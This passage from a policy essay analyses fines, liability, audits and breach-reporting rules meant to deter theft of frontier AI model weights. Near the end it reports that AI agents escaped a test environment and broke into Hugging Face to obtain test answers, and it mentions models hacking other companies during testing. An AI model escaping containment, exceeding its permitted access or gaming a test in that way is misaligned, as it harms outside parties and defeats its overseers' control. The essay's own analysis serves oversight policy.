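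American caps on fines are much lower. California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that New York's legislature originally passed set those limits at $10 million and $30 million.

| Law | Highest penalty | Extra security effort by the example lab (illustrative) |
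|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (here, $2 billion) | $19 million a year |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $10,000 a year |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $10,000 to $30,000 a year |

The right-hand column assumes that the lab owes the maximum penalty whenever the regulator learns of a breach. This overstates the lab's liability, since none of the laws penalises a lab simply for being breached. The EU fines labs for failing in a duty, such as the duty to secure a model adequately. SB 53 penalises a developer that doesn't publish what it must, makes false statements, fails to report a critical incident or departs from its own published framework, and the RAISE Act is much the same. A single theft might involve several violations, but it would take 150,000 of them at California's maximum to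 reach the $150 billion required by Becker's rule.

Penalties of $1 million can be enough to make a company file a report, so the drafters did not necessarily miscalculate. But they are too small to also cover the cost of a stolen model.

Even the $2 billion cap would greatly improve security in one case. On the threshold curve from the previous section, where half-measures against a state achieve almost nothing, the example lab adds no security because accepting a 40% risk is slightly cheaper. An expected fine of $400 million would lead it to spend about $731 million, cutting its risk to 4.7%. But this works only if the lab is already close to finding the spending worthwhile. If a breach cost the lab itself $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion, it would still spend nothing under the same fine. A regulator would have to know a lot about the lab's private losses to tell whether the fine would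 work.

### When the lab cannot pay

Raising the legal ceiling would help only up to the amount the lab can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. In one of his examples, someone with $30,000 who may have to pay $100,000 for an accident will behave as if the liability were $30,000, since that is the most they can lose. In another, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility may build the plant anyway and then spend too little on safety, because its owners can lose at most $100 million.

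In Shavell's model, a party that must pay for every accident takes no care if its assets are small enough. Above that point, it takes more care the more assets it has. For the example lab, this means the fine in the formula becomes the smaller of F and whatever the lab can pay. If the lab can pay $20 billion, any fine above that has the same effect as a fine of $20 billion, and the lab spends about $296 million.

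Poor detection makes this worse. Suppose the lab can pay exactly $30 billion, enough to compensate everyone for the external loss. If only one breach in five is detected, the lab needs to face a fine of $150 billion, and it can pay only a fifth of that. It then spends $350 million on security, less than half of what the public needs it to spend. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, complained that scholars used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" interchangeably, although an injurer who cannot pay is different from one whom nobody catches. A lab that has copied its weights onto badly guarded machines may be both unable to pay and unlikely to be caught.

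Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined whether each of the main AI companies could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion and survive. Trout, who works at an AI underwriting company, chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive it, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. Anthropic and OpenAI were harder to judge, because neither was likely to have the cash, but both might have raised it from investors if the disaster itself did not scare them away. Trout thought xAI somewhat safer, partly because the world's richest man backed it.

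Those judgments used figures from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $2 billion. The company now takes in more than that every two weeks, so it would look much safer on the same test. But not all of that revenue is available to pay a fine. Anthropic's November filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, and the company made an operating loss in the quarter. And $20 billion is less than a seventh of the fine the example lab needs to face.

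Trout also pointed out that much of a startup's value lies in its algorithms and its people. These assets are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and in California, where non-compete clauses are void, the people can leave. Weight theft makes the problem worse because the stolen model may be the lab's most valuable asset, and the lab would owe the fine just when that asset had lost much of its value.

Trout nevertheless concluded that judgment-proofness is not the main thing distorting the frontier labs' incentives, which surprised him because he had argued the opposite in earlier work. The standard model counts only the money a company has today and ignores future profits and everything else its owners would lose in a bankruptcy. Trout doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a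 major accident. He thought the race for market share mattered more.

I find this argument persuasive for the largest labs, but it does not show that a fine would work. A $150 billion fine would at least threaten owners who stand to lose a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the law caps fines far below the amount that would bankrupt the company. But if Altman and Musk would shrug off a requirement to hold $80 billion, I doubt a remote chance of a fine would influence them much. The older worry still applies to smaller labs. Trout cited studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence that companies took less care when they could not pay for the damage.

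### Making a smaller fine go further

Some legal rules work with smaller fines than others. The analysis so far assumes strict liability, under which the lab pays for any breach, however careful it has been. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if its security fell below a required level. Shavell showed that negligence gives a judgment-proof party a stronger reason to take care, because meeting the required level removes its liability, while under strict liability each extra precaution only makes liability less likely.

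Suppose the example lab is required to spend $750 million a year on security. Meeting this standard costs it $800 million, including its own expected loss from the breaches that still happen. If the fine is about $35 billion, the lab's cheapest way to fall short of the standard is to spend $375 million and expect to lose another $425 million to breaches and fines, which also totals $800 million. Any larger fine therefore makes the lab meet the standard in full, whereas strict liability required a fine of $150 billion to get the same result.

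However, somebody has to decide after a breach whether the lab had been making enough effort. This brings back the problem of hidden action, though in a milder form. Investigators who know how a thief got in can look for specific failures, such as an unread alert, which is easier than inspecting a whole company for neglect when no breach has occurred. They will still make mistakes. A lab may spend more than the standard requires if it fears an unfair verdict, or less if it expects to persuade investigators that it did enough. And $35 billion is still far above any of the legal ceilings.

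Shavell also listed ways to put more assets at stake. The state can require a company to hold a minimum amount of assets before it starts a dangerous activity, though this shuts out companies that could pay for the average harm but not the worst case. His example is a hypothetical chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring owners to hold $2 million would exclude some who would gladly pay the $100,000. In AI, a minimum in the tens of billions of dollars would leave only the technology giants in the field.

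Courts can also hold a parent company or some other party liable for the injurer's actions. This works if the other party has money and some control over what the injurer does. Without such liability, an AI lab could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Under a standard theorem, it makes no difference how a regulator divides a penalty among the people responsible. Pommey (2026) showed that the theorem fails for firms whose members may be unable to pay and whose safety effort the regulator cannot observe, so it matters whether the regulator penalizes the company, its owners or its managers.

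The last resort is criminal law. Becker, who favoured fines, accepted that they are not enough when the harm exceeds what offenders own. The threat of prison may deter a chief executive when a fine would fall only on the company. But prison would be a harsh punishment for a failure that often consists of hundreds of small lapses by different people, and a prosecutor would find it as hard as everyone else to discover the theft.

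### How often breaches come to light

Nobody knows how likely thefts from AI labs are to be detected, so the example lab's figure of 0.2 is an assumption. A probability that low is easy to get, because somebody has to notice the breach, trace it to the lab and get the news to the regulator. If each step succeeds a little under 60% of the time, all three succeed about 20% of the time.

The public record for 2025 and 2026 is thin and mostly covers incidents that outsiders brought to the labs' attention. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse traffic on its website for developers, and obtained names, email addresses and similar details. According to OpenAI's notice, Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25, and OpenAI told the public the next day. The other two cases, discussed earlier, are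 the contractors' misuse of Anthropic's models, which an outside tip revealed in April 2026, and Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI that July. Hacktron's researchers used an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

No one has reported a theft of weights in any of these three cases. They are also the sort of incident that tends to become public, since Mixpanel had customers to warn and a security startup that breaks into OpenAI has every reason to publicize it. A spy who copies a model, by contrast, will try to keep the theft secret.

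An older case shows how long a breach can stay secret after a lab discovers it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, and the breach became public only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. During those fifteen months, a regulator that could fine labs only for breaches it heard about could not have fined OpenAI for this one.

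Figures for companies in general are more encouraging, but they include attacks by ransomware gangs, who announce themselves to collect a ransom. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the intruders it investigated in 2024 had been inside for a median of 11 days before anyone noticed. In 57% of the cases, the victim first heard about the intrusion from someone outside the company. State hackers can remain undetected for much longer. In September 2025, Google's researchers linked suspected Chinese spies to a campaign against American law firms, software providers and technology companies, in which the intruders had been inside for an average of 393 days.

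The average of 393 days may understate the delay, because it includes only intrusions that somebody eventually found. The figures show that detection is slow when the thief works for a state, but a regulator can't use them to estimate what share of thefts it will ever hear about.

Delay also weakens the fine. At an interest rate of 10%, a fine paid five years after the breach counts for only about 62% of its face value when the company decides how much to spend on security. The managers who made that decision may have left by then.

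### How little a clean record reveals

If large fines are not feasible, a regulator could still try to learn from experience which labs are careful, but it would learn slowly. In the earlier example of the night watchman, years without a burglary raised the owner's confidence only slowly, even though the owner always learned of a burglary. A regulator would learn more slowly still, because it misses some breaches.

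The example lab has a 10% chance of a breach each year if it is careless and spends only the $150 million that is in its own interest, and a 2.5% chance if it is careful and spends the $750 million that the public needs. With the illustrative detection probability of 20%, the regulator observes a breach in only 2% of years for the careless lab and 0.5% for the careful one.

Suppose the regulator starts out thinking that the lab is equally likely to be either, and ten years pass without a known breach. The chance of such a record is 0.98^10, or about 82%, for the careless lab and 0.995^10, or about 95%, for the careful one. The regulator's belief that the lab is careful should therefore be

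0.951 / (0.951 + 0.817) ≈ 54%.

If the regulator detects 20% of breaches, a decade without a detected breach raises its confidence in the lab by only four percentage points. It would need about 145 years without one to become 90% confident, and no frontier lab has existed for even 20. If the regulator detected every breach, a decade without one would raise its confidence to 69%.

A known breach is stronger evidence, and should raise the regulator's belief that the lab is careless from 50% to 80%. But under strict liability, a careful lab owes the same $150 billion as a careless one. One in five of the labs that the regulator bankrupts for a breach would have been taking all the care the public could ask for. A government may well be unwilling to bankrupt a lab that might have been careful, especially if the lab is important to the country's economy or armed forces. If the lab expects the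 government to back down, it can give the fine less weight when deciding how much effort to put into security.

The odds also favor a manager who wants to cut corners. Someone who runs the careless lab for five years has about a 90% chance of leaving before anyone discovers a breach, while the money and research time saved in those years are certain.

### What fines do well

Outcome-based penalties are still useful, chiefly because they draw on what the lab knows. A regulator that writes rules has to decide which precautions are worth their cost, and it will sometimes choose badly. A lab that is fined for breaches can work this out for itself, because it knows which researchers need access to the weights and which old servers are overdue for replacement. Fines also encourage effort that no inspector could measure, such as the care an engineer takes when tired.

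*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2011) identifies another advantage of liability. To tax a risky activity, the state must estimate the expected harm, whereas under liability the injurer pays for the harm that occurs. In Shavell's model, the state should use liability as fully as it can and add a tax only to make up for injurers who escape suit. If 20% of weight thefts were detected, the tax would have to make up for four-fifths of the harm. The right tax on a lab would depend on its chance of a breach, which depends on effort the regulator cannot see.

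Fines should work well for breaches that are frequent, fairly small and easy to notice. Thefts of customer data, for example, rarely stay secret for long, because criminals tend to sell the data or demand a ransom for it. Suppose such a theft does $50 million of harm to people outside the lab and has an 80% chance of coming to light (illustrative numbers). For the expected fine to equal the harm, the fine must be $62.5 million, which a large lab can pay and a legislature might conceivably allow. These thefts also happen often enough for a regulator to learn something from the record.

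This suggests using penalties for small breaches to deter large ones. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the harm done, when an AI system causes modest harm that could easily have been catastrophic. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while it is still solvent.

The same idea could apply to near misses in security. Suppose, again for illustration, that the example lab can expect ten lesser intrusions that might have led to a theft of weights for each theft that occurs, that the same precautions prevent both, and that the regulator learns of 80% of the lesser ones. A fine of $3.75 billion for each near miss the regulator learns of would then give the lab the same incentive as a $150 billion fine for theft, and a large lab could pay the smaller fine. The regulator would also see results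 within a few years, since a lab spending $150 million would have about one near miss a year.

This is probably the best case for using fines to control weight theft, but it has weaknesses. For the calculation, the regulator has to estimate the ratio of near misses to thefts and the harm that a theft would have done, and liability was supposed to make estimating expected harm unnecessary. The lab may also find precautions that stop the lesser intrusions and do nothing against a state. Phishing-resistant logins would reduce the number of hijacked employee accounts, but they wouldn't stop an employee whom a foreign government had recruited. The fines would also give the lab more reason to keep quiet about near misses, which is a problem for the design of reporting rules.

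The effect of any fine also depends on what the lab believes. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is more optimistic than society about the harm its AI may do. The regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs, and taxes on either expected or actual harm fail to produce the best outcome. The model is about when to test and release an AI system, but the same problem applies to security. If the example lab thinks its chance of a breach is half the true figure, it will respond to a correctly calculated fine of $150 billion by spending about $516 million on security instead of $750 million. A required level of security doesn't have this weakness, because even an optimistic lab has to meet it.

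### Choosing between liability and regulation

Governments face this choice with many kinds of danger. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published as a journal article in 1984), Shavell named four factors that should decide it: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought legal systems were broadly right to leave everyday accidents mostly to the courts and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

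Knowledge about weight theft is split between labs and governments. A lab knows its own systems better than any official could, which favours liability. But governments may know more about the attackers, because their intelligence agencies watch foreign hackers and do some hacking themselves, so even a lab with excellent engineers might prepare for the wrong attackers. Governments also have more reason to study what a hostile state could do with a stolen model.

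Labs' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer regulation for smaller labs and, if fines are as large as Becker's rule requires, for most of the larger ones too. The chance that a lab would never be sued is an even stronger reason. A victim of a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used a stolen model, that the model came from the lab being sued, and that the lab's carelessness let the thief in. Years might have passed, and thousands of other victims might each have lost too little to justify suing.

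After a theft of weights, there may be no admission and no obvious victim. Liability has a good chance of working for another sort of harm that labs have caused. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing (Huo, 2026, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*), and the victims were companies with lawyers. Even in such a case, outsiders may still struggle to find out how serious the harm was. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) described calls for more transparency about OpenAI's incident.

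Liability is usually cheaper to run than inspection, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors must be paid every year. With so few frontier labs, this difference matters little. In the illustrative figures, moving the example lab from the security effort it would choose to the effort the public would choose saves $1.8 billion a year. An inspectorate that cost $50 million a year would use up less than 3% of that.

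Two of Shavell's four conditions, the ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit, therefore favour regulating security against weight theft directly. Knowledge supports each approach in some respects, and running costs favour liability only slightly. On balance the case for regulation is stronger, but that is no reason to drop liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator sets the wrong standard for some companies because it doesn't know enough about them, and liability gives too weak an incentive because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. Because these failings have different causes, each method can partly compensate for the other. Liability would still give a lab that had met every written requirement a reason to fix a weakness that only its own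 engineers knew about.

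## Requiring breach reports without rewarding labs for not looking

A regulator can fine a lab for a breach only if it learns of the breach, and the lab is usually best placed to know. The regulator can require labs to report breaches, but a report exposes the lab to fines, lawsuits and embarrassment. A lab that never discovers a breach can avoid all of these, usually without breaking a reporting law.

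### Why a fine can discourage monitoring

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) studies this problem in companies whose employees break the law. It distinguishes preventive measures, which make an offence harder to commit, from policing measures such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, which make it more likely that someone is punished for it. Tighter security at a drug warehouse is a preventive measure, while recording brokers' phone calls at a securities firm is a policing measure.

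Policing changes a company's expected fines in two ways. It discourages some offences, but it also brings to light offences that happen anyway. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and each offence has a 1/5 chance of coming to light. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the chance rises to 1/2. If the company owes F for each offence that comes to light, it expects to pay

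5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring, and

3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F with it.

Monitoring would prevent two offences out of five, yet the company is better off without it. Raising the fine makes this worse, because the expected fines with and without monitoring grow in proportion and the gap between them widens.

Even where monitoring reduces a company's fines, the company may gain too little from it. Arlen and Kraakman changed the example so that monitoring leaves two offences, each with a 1/3 chance of being detected. Expected fines then fall from F to two-thirds of F. If each offence does harm h and the fine follows Becker's rule, F = 3h. Monitoring therefore saves the company h, but it prevents three offences that would have done 3h of harm.

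The example lab, whose numbers are illustrative, has a strong financial reason not to look for breaches. Under a $150 billion fine and a detection probability of 0.2, it spends $750 million a year on prevention, and its total expected cost is $1.55 billion. If it stops reading its logs and the detection probability falls to 0.05, the expected cost of a breach falls too, so the lab cuts prevention to about $386 million. Its total expected cost drops to about $822 million, which saves it $728 million a year, plus the wages of the people who read the logs. Its chance of a breach rises from 2.5% to 4.6%.

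If the lab starts with no monitoring, a free system that would raise the detection probability from 0.05 to 0.2 would have to stop about 70% of thefts before the lab would want to switch it on. If the fine is only $2 billion, close to the EU maximum for a large lab, the system would have to stop about 12.5%, and not looking would save the lab just $28 million a year. Smaller fines therefore give a lab less reason to stay ignorant, though they also do little to deter carelessness.

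Arlen and Kraakman's theory fits insider theft best. An employee who knows that someone reviews the logs may decide not to copy the weights. A hacker abroad has little to fear from a report to an American agency, so monitoring mainly helps by letting the lab remove the hacker before the weights are stolen. That benefit depends on how quickly the lab reacts. If the lab usually discovers a theft only afterward, monitoring does little for it except create liability.

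The same worry appears in debates about corporate crime. Coffee (2022) described critics who argue that harsh penalties lead companies to monitor less and invest less in compliance, partly because discovering and reporting a crime becomes so expensive.

Arlen and Kraakman proposed making part of a company's liability depend on whether it monitors. If monitoring costs M and a company expects to owe 2M for failing to monitor, it will monitor. But if the rule excused every company that monitored, those companies would no longer pay for the harm they cause, so Arlen and Kraakman preferred a composite system. A company that fails to monitor, investigate or report pays a very high fine, and one that does all three pays a lower fine, still equal to the harm divided by the detection probability. They found that the US Sentencing Guidelines, which already reduced fines for companies with compliance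 programmes, did not give companies the right incentives to do these things.

For the example lab, even the lower fine would be $150 billion if the detection probability stayed at 0.2. The lab could not pay that, so the threat of a higher fine would add nothing. A composite system can work only if the lower fine leaves the lab with something more to lose.

### How often a regulator has to check

A regulator could instead punish silence, which is a separate offence from being breached. Laube and Böhme, in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (2015, published as a journal article in 2016), modelled a law of this kind. The regulator is the principal and two identical firms are the agents. Events happen in this order:

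1. Each firm chooses how much to spend on preventing breaches. A firm that spends nothing is certain to suffer one, and a breach at one firm may spread to the other.
2. A firm that suffers a breach notices it with probability 1 − ε. Laube and Böhme set ε at 20%, which they considered optimistic, because even the best systems in an earlier test had caught only about 80% of attacks.
3. A firm that has noticed a breach decides whether to report it. The authority uses reports to advise firms, which makes breaches less likely to spread.
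4. The authority audits silent firms at random, each with probability a. An audit finds any breach that happened.

Every breach costs the firm a direct loss, q1. A firm that reports also bears a disclosure cost, q2, which includes paperwork and lost customers. A silent firm avoids that cost unless an audit exposes the breach, in which case it pays q2 plus a sanction, S. Reporting is therefore the cheaper choice when

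q2 ≤ a(q2 + S),

and the lowest audit probability that makes firms report is

a_min = q2 / (q2 + S).

Laube and Böhme measured everything in units of the direct loss. With a disclosure cost of 0.2 and a sanction of 1, the authority has to audit each silent firm with probability 0.2/1.2, or 1/6. Less frequent audits make firms spend more on prevention but produce no reports. Without audits, no sanction is large enough to make firms report.

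Applying these proportions to the example lab, whose private loss from a breach is $2 billion, gives a disclosure cost of $400 million (again, illustrative) and a sanction of $2 billion. An audit probability of 1/6 is then enough. If the sanction is California's $1 million, the probability has to be 400/401, or more than 99%.

Real audits will miss some breaches, especially those by intelligence services. If audits find only half of them, the regulator has to audit the example lab with probability 1/3. If audits find fewer than one in six, the lab would do better not to report a breach even if the regulator audited it every year.

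Laube and Böhme worried about the number of audits. If the disclosure cost, direct loss and sanction are all equal, the required audit probability is 50%, so they calculated that Germany would need more than 40,000 audits for its roughly 80,000 firms with over 50 employees. Frontier AI would need far fewer. Twelve companies had published safety policies when METR compared them, and auditing half would take six audits.

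### When audits punish ignorance

In this model, an auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the firm hid it or never knew about it, so the firm pays the sanction either way. At the lowest audit probability that produces reports, the example lab expects a breach to cost it an extra $400 million whether it reports the breach, hides it or fails to notice it. The lab therefore has enough reason to report the breaches it finds, but no reason to get better at detecting them.

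More frequent audits would give the lab a reason to look for breaches. If the audit probability rises from 1/6 to 1/3, an unnoticed breach costs the lab an extra $800 million on average, while a reported one still costs $400 million. But the lab also pays more for breaches it honestly tried to find and missed. In Laube and Böhme's model, once firms are reporting, any further increase in audits raises total cost, and very frequent audits make firms spend too much on security.

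Excusing ignorance creates the opposite problem. Suppose the regulator could prove concealment and punished only that. With an audit probability of 1/6, disclosure would cost the example lab $400 million for a breach it notices and reports, but an average of about $67 million for one it never notices, because the public would learn of that breach only if an auditor came. The lab would therefore save about $333 million for each breach it failed to notice.

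The next table gives results from Laube and Böhme's formulas for two cases, using constants from their figures. Spending and cost are per firm, in units of the direct loss from a breach. Reports allow the authority to make a breach 16% less likely to spread.

| | No audits | Audits with probability 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| **30% chance that a breach spreads** | | |
| Security spending | 0.33 | 0.40 |
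| Chance of a breach | 45% | 35% |
| Total cost | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| **80% chance that a breach spreads** | | |
| Security spending | 0 | 0.33 |
| Chance of a breach | 100% | 53% |
| Total cost | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Audits make firms safer but cost more than they save when breaches seldom spread. When breaches spread easily, each of the two firms gives up on security because the other is likely to infect it anyway, and audits lead both to start spending. In general, Laube and Böhme found that mandatory reporting is worthwhile when breaches spread easily, disclosure is cheap, firms notice most of their breaches and the authority gives useful advice. They knew of no evidence that authorities can turn breach reports into good advice, and called mandatory reporting laws questionable without it.

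That conclusion is probably too pessimistic for AI labs, mainly because the model has no victims apart from the two firms. Audits in the low-spread case reduce the chance of a breach by about nine percentage points, which would justify their cost if each breach did outsiders at least 0.57 times as much harm as it did the firm. For the example lab, the external loss is 15 times the private one. A lesser reason is that Laube and Böhme counted sanctions as a cost to society, while Becker treated fines as money that changes hands. Leaving the sanctions out only lowers the 0.83 in the table to 0.81. The model does leave out the cost of the audits, but with so few labs this would be small compared with the harm from a theft.

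A companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), models firms that divide their security spending between detecting breaches and preventing them. Firms that had to share information spent too much on detection and too little on prevention, although some enforcement practices could shift their priorities back towards prevention. This is the reverse of what Arlen and Kraakman feared. A plausible explanation is that a fine for being breached discourages firms from looking for breaches, while a sanction for unreported breaches encourages them to look. A lab subject to both could spend too much or too little on detection, so a regulator should check how a lab divides its budget before pushing it towards more monitoring.

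### What companies do with bad news

Most of the evidence comes from thefts of personal data, because since the early 2000s American states have required companies to notify the people affected. States passed these laws at different times, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states with and without a law. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

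A 6.1% effect is worthwhile, but some of it may come from victims protecting themselves. *Public disclosure of data breaches* (Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti, 2014) models customers who can respond to a notice by watching their credit reports or closing fraudulent accounts, and a company that chooses between preventing breaches and cleaning up after them. Someone who might be harmed by a stolen AI model can do very little with a notice, so a report of weight theft is useful mainly to governments, other labs and the owners of systems the thief might attack.

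Companies also seem to hide their worst breaches. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came out, compared with 0.7% for a disclosed one. They inferred that managers withhold the more severe attacks, and estimated that managers tend to disclose only when investors already think an attack is at least 40% likely. Some of the larger fall could be investors punishing the cover-up. The sample also excludes withheld attacks that were never discovered.

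$400 million may be a low estimate of what disclosing a breach would cost a lab. Laube and Böhme cited a study in which companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. For a lab worth $500 billion, that would be $10.5 billion. A regulator that relied on a $2 billion sanction would then need an 84% chance of auditing each lab that reported no breach.

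Some companies also avoid writing down what they find. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others who handle breaches. They found that companies often let an outside lawyer hire and direct the investigators, so that attorney-client privilege may keep the findings out of court. To protect the privilege, lawyers may tell investigators not to write a report or to leave out their recommendations. This can make it hard for the company's own security staff to learn what went wrong. If a regulator asks such a company for its report on a breach, the company may truthfully answer that it doesn't have one.

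### What AI labs have to report

The main rules for frontier labs treat a theft of weights quite differently.

| Rule | When a theft of weights must be reported | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | If it results in death or bodily injury | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | If it results in death or bodily injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
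| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes copying of the weights | The European Commission's AI Office | 5 days |

Both state laws also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California, that notice goes to a suitable authority such as the police, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The EU code's deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Labs then send updates until the incident is resolved, followed by a final report.

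The condition about death or injury leaves a serious gap in the American laws. Someone who copies a lab's weights and keeps them for two years has not yet injured anybody, so the lab has nothing to report during the period when a warning would be most useful. If someone later uses the model to hurt people, investigators may never connect the attack with the theft. Anthropic's policy proposal goes further than California's law because, under the proposal, copying the weights is enough to count as an incident.

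In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found that California, New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same words. The definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

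In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to this case and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody was hurt, and it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone or had simply used every means available. Deciding whether an incident meets such a definition often requires the information that a report is supposed to provide.

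Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know, among other things, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and how quickly it then alerted those affected. This case involved harm done by a lab's agents rather than a theft from a lab, but a theft report can also be late because the lab was slow to discover the theft or slow to report it. A deadline shortens the delay between discovery and report, but discovering the theft sooner requires better monitoring.

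The wording of a reporting deadline affects how long a lab can wait. New York's 72-hour period starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened or reasonably believes so, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. A lab therefore cannot delay its report until an investigation removes all doubt. But the period does not start if the lab has too little evidence to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

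Neither state has a good way to detect unreported breaches. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York dropped both outside audits and whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Whistleblowers can partly replace auditors, since a lab's incentive to report depends only on the chance that somebody exposes it. But with a $1 million sanction, the example lab would prefer to report only if that chance were almost 100%.

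European privacy law shows that a legislature can set a large penalty for not reporting a breach. Companies normally have 72 hours to tell a regulator about a personal data breach. *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the EU Data Breach Notification Obligation* (Nieuwesteeg and Faure, 2018) reports that the maximum fine for failing to do so is €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher. American state breach laws usually cap fines at a few hundred thousand dollars. For a lab with annual revenue of $68 billion, the European maximum would be $1.36 billion. If disclosure cost the lab $400 million, the required audit probability would be about 23%.

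### Making it cheaper to report

A regulator can lower the cost of disclosure instead of raising the sanction. California and New York both do this by keeping incident reports confidential. CalMatters (2025) reported that California's reports are exempt from public records requests and go to legislators and the governor, and that even those copies may be redacted if companies claim trade secrecy. Confidentiality reduces outside scrutiny, but it may still be worthwhile. If it cuts the example lab's disclosure cost from $400 million to $100 million, a $2 billion sanction requires an audit probability of only about 5%.

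A regulator can also charge less for a breach that the lab reports itself. *Optimal Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that this need not weaken deterrence. If the example lab knows of a breach and has a 20% chance of having to pay $150 billion if it stays silent, its expected payment is $30 billion. It should therefore prefer to report the breach and pay a guaranteed fine of slightly less than $30 billion. The lab still has nearly the same reason to prevent breaches, and the regulator learns of them without investigating.

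The discount has to be larger if the lab must first pay to find the breach. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring costs $20 million a year and would find 60% of thefts, and that outsiders expose 20% whether or not the lab looks. If the fine for a self-reported breach is $30 billion, looking doesn't reduce the fines the lab expects to pay. The fine has to fall to about $28.7 billion before the monitoring pays for itself. Because a breach then costs the lab slightly less, the lab also cuts prevention spending from $750 million to $740 million, a small loss in prevention compared with the benefit of learning of so many more thefts.

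The discount is much less effective when the full fine is only $2 billion. To make the same monitoring worthwhile, the regulator would have to reduce the self-reported fine to about $43 million, assuming disclosure itself costs nothing. If disclosure costs the lab $400 million, even complete forgiveness would be worth only about $4 million a year, far less than the monitoring costs. A lab might still buy the monitoring to protect its own business, but the discount would add little incentive. Leniency is most useful when the penalty for not reporting is severe and the report stays confidential.

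Regulators should treat near misses more generously, because near misses do little harm and can reveal a lot. In American aviation, for example, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Arnold and Llerena suggested that AI laws could let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. But there are only a few frontier labs, so a well-informed reader could often guess which one a report described. Regulators also can't use anonymous reports to judge a particular lab's effort.

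Protecting these reports conflicts with fining near misses to deter theft. In the earlier example, a fine of $3.75 billion per near miss gave the lab the right incentive if the regulator learned of 80% of them. If the lab could reduce that share to 20%, it would save $728 million a year, the same amount it would save by hiding thefts under the $150 billion fine. A regulator could forgive the near misses that a lab reports and fine the ones it discovers itself, but a lab that reported everything would then pay nothing, however many near misses it had. A regulator probably has to choose between learning about lesser intrusions and punishing them. Learning about them seems more valuable for now, because nobody yet knows how many near misses a typical lab has.

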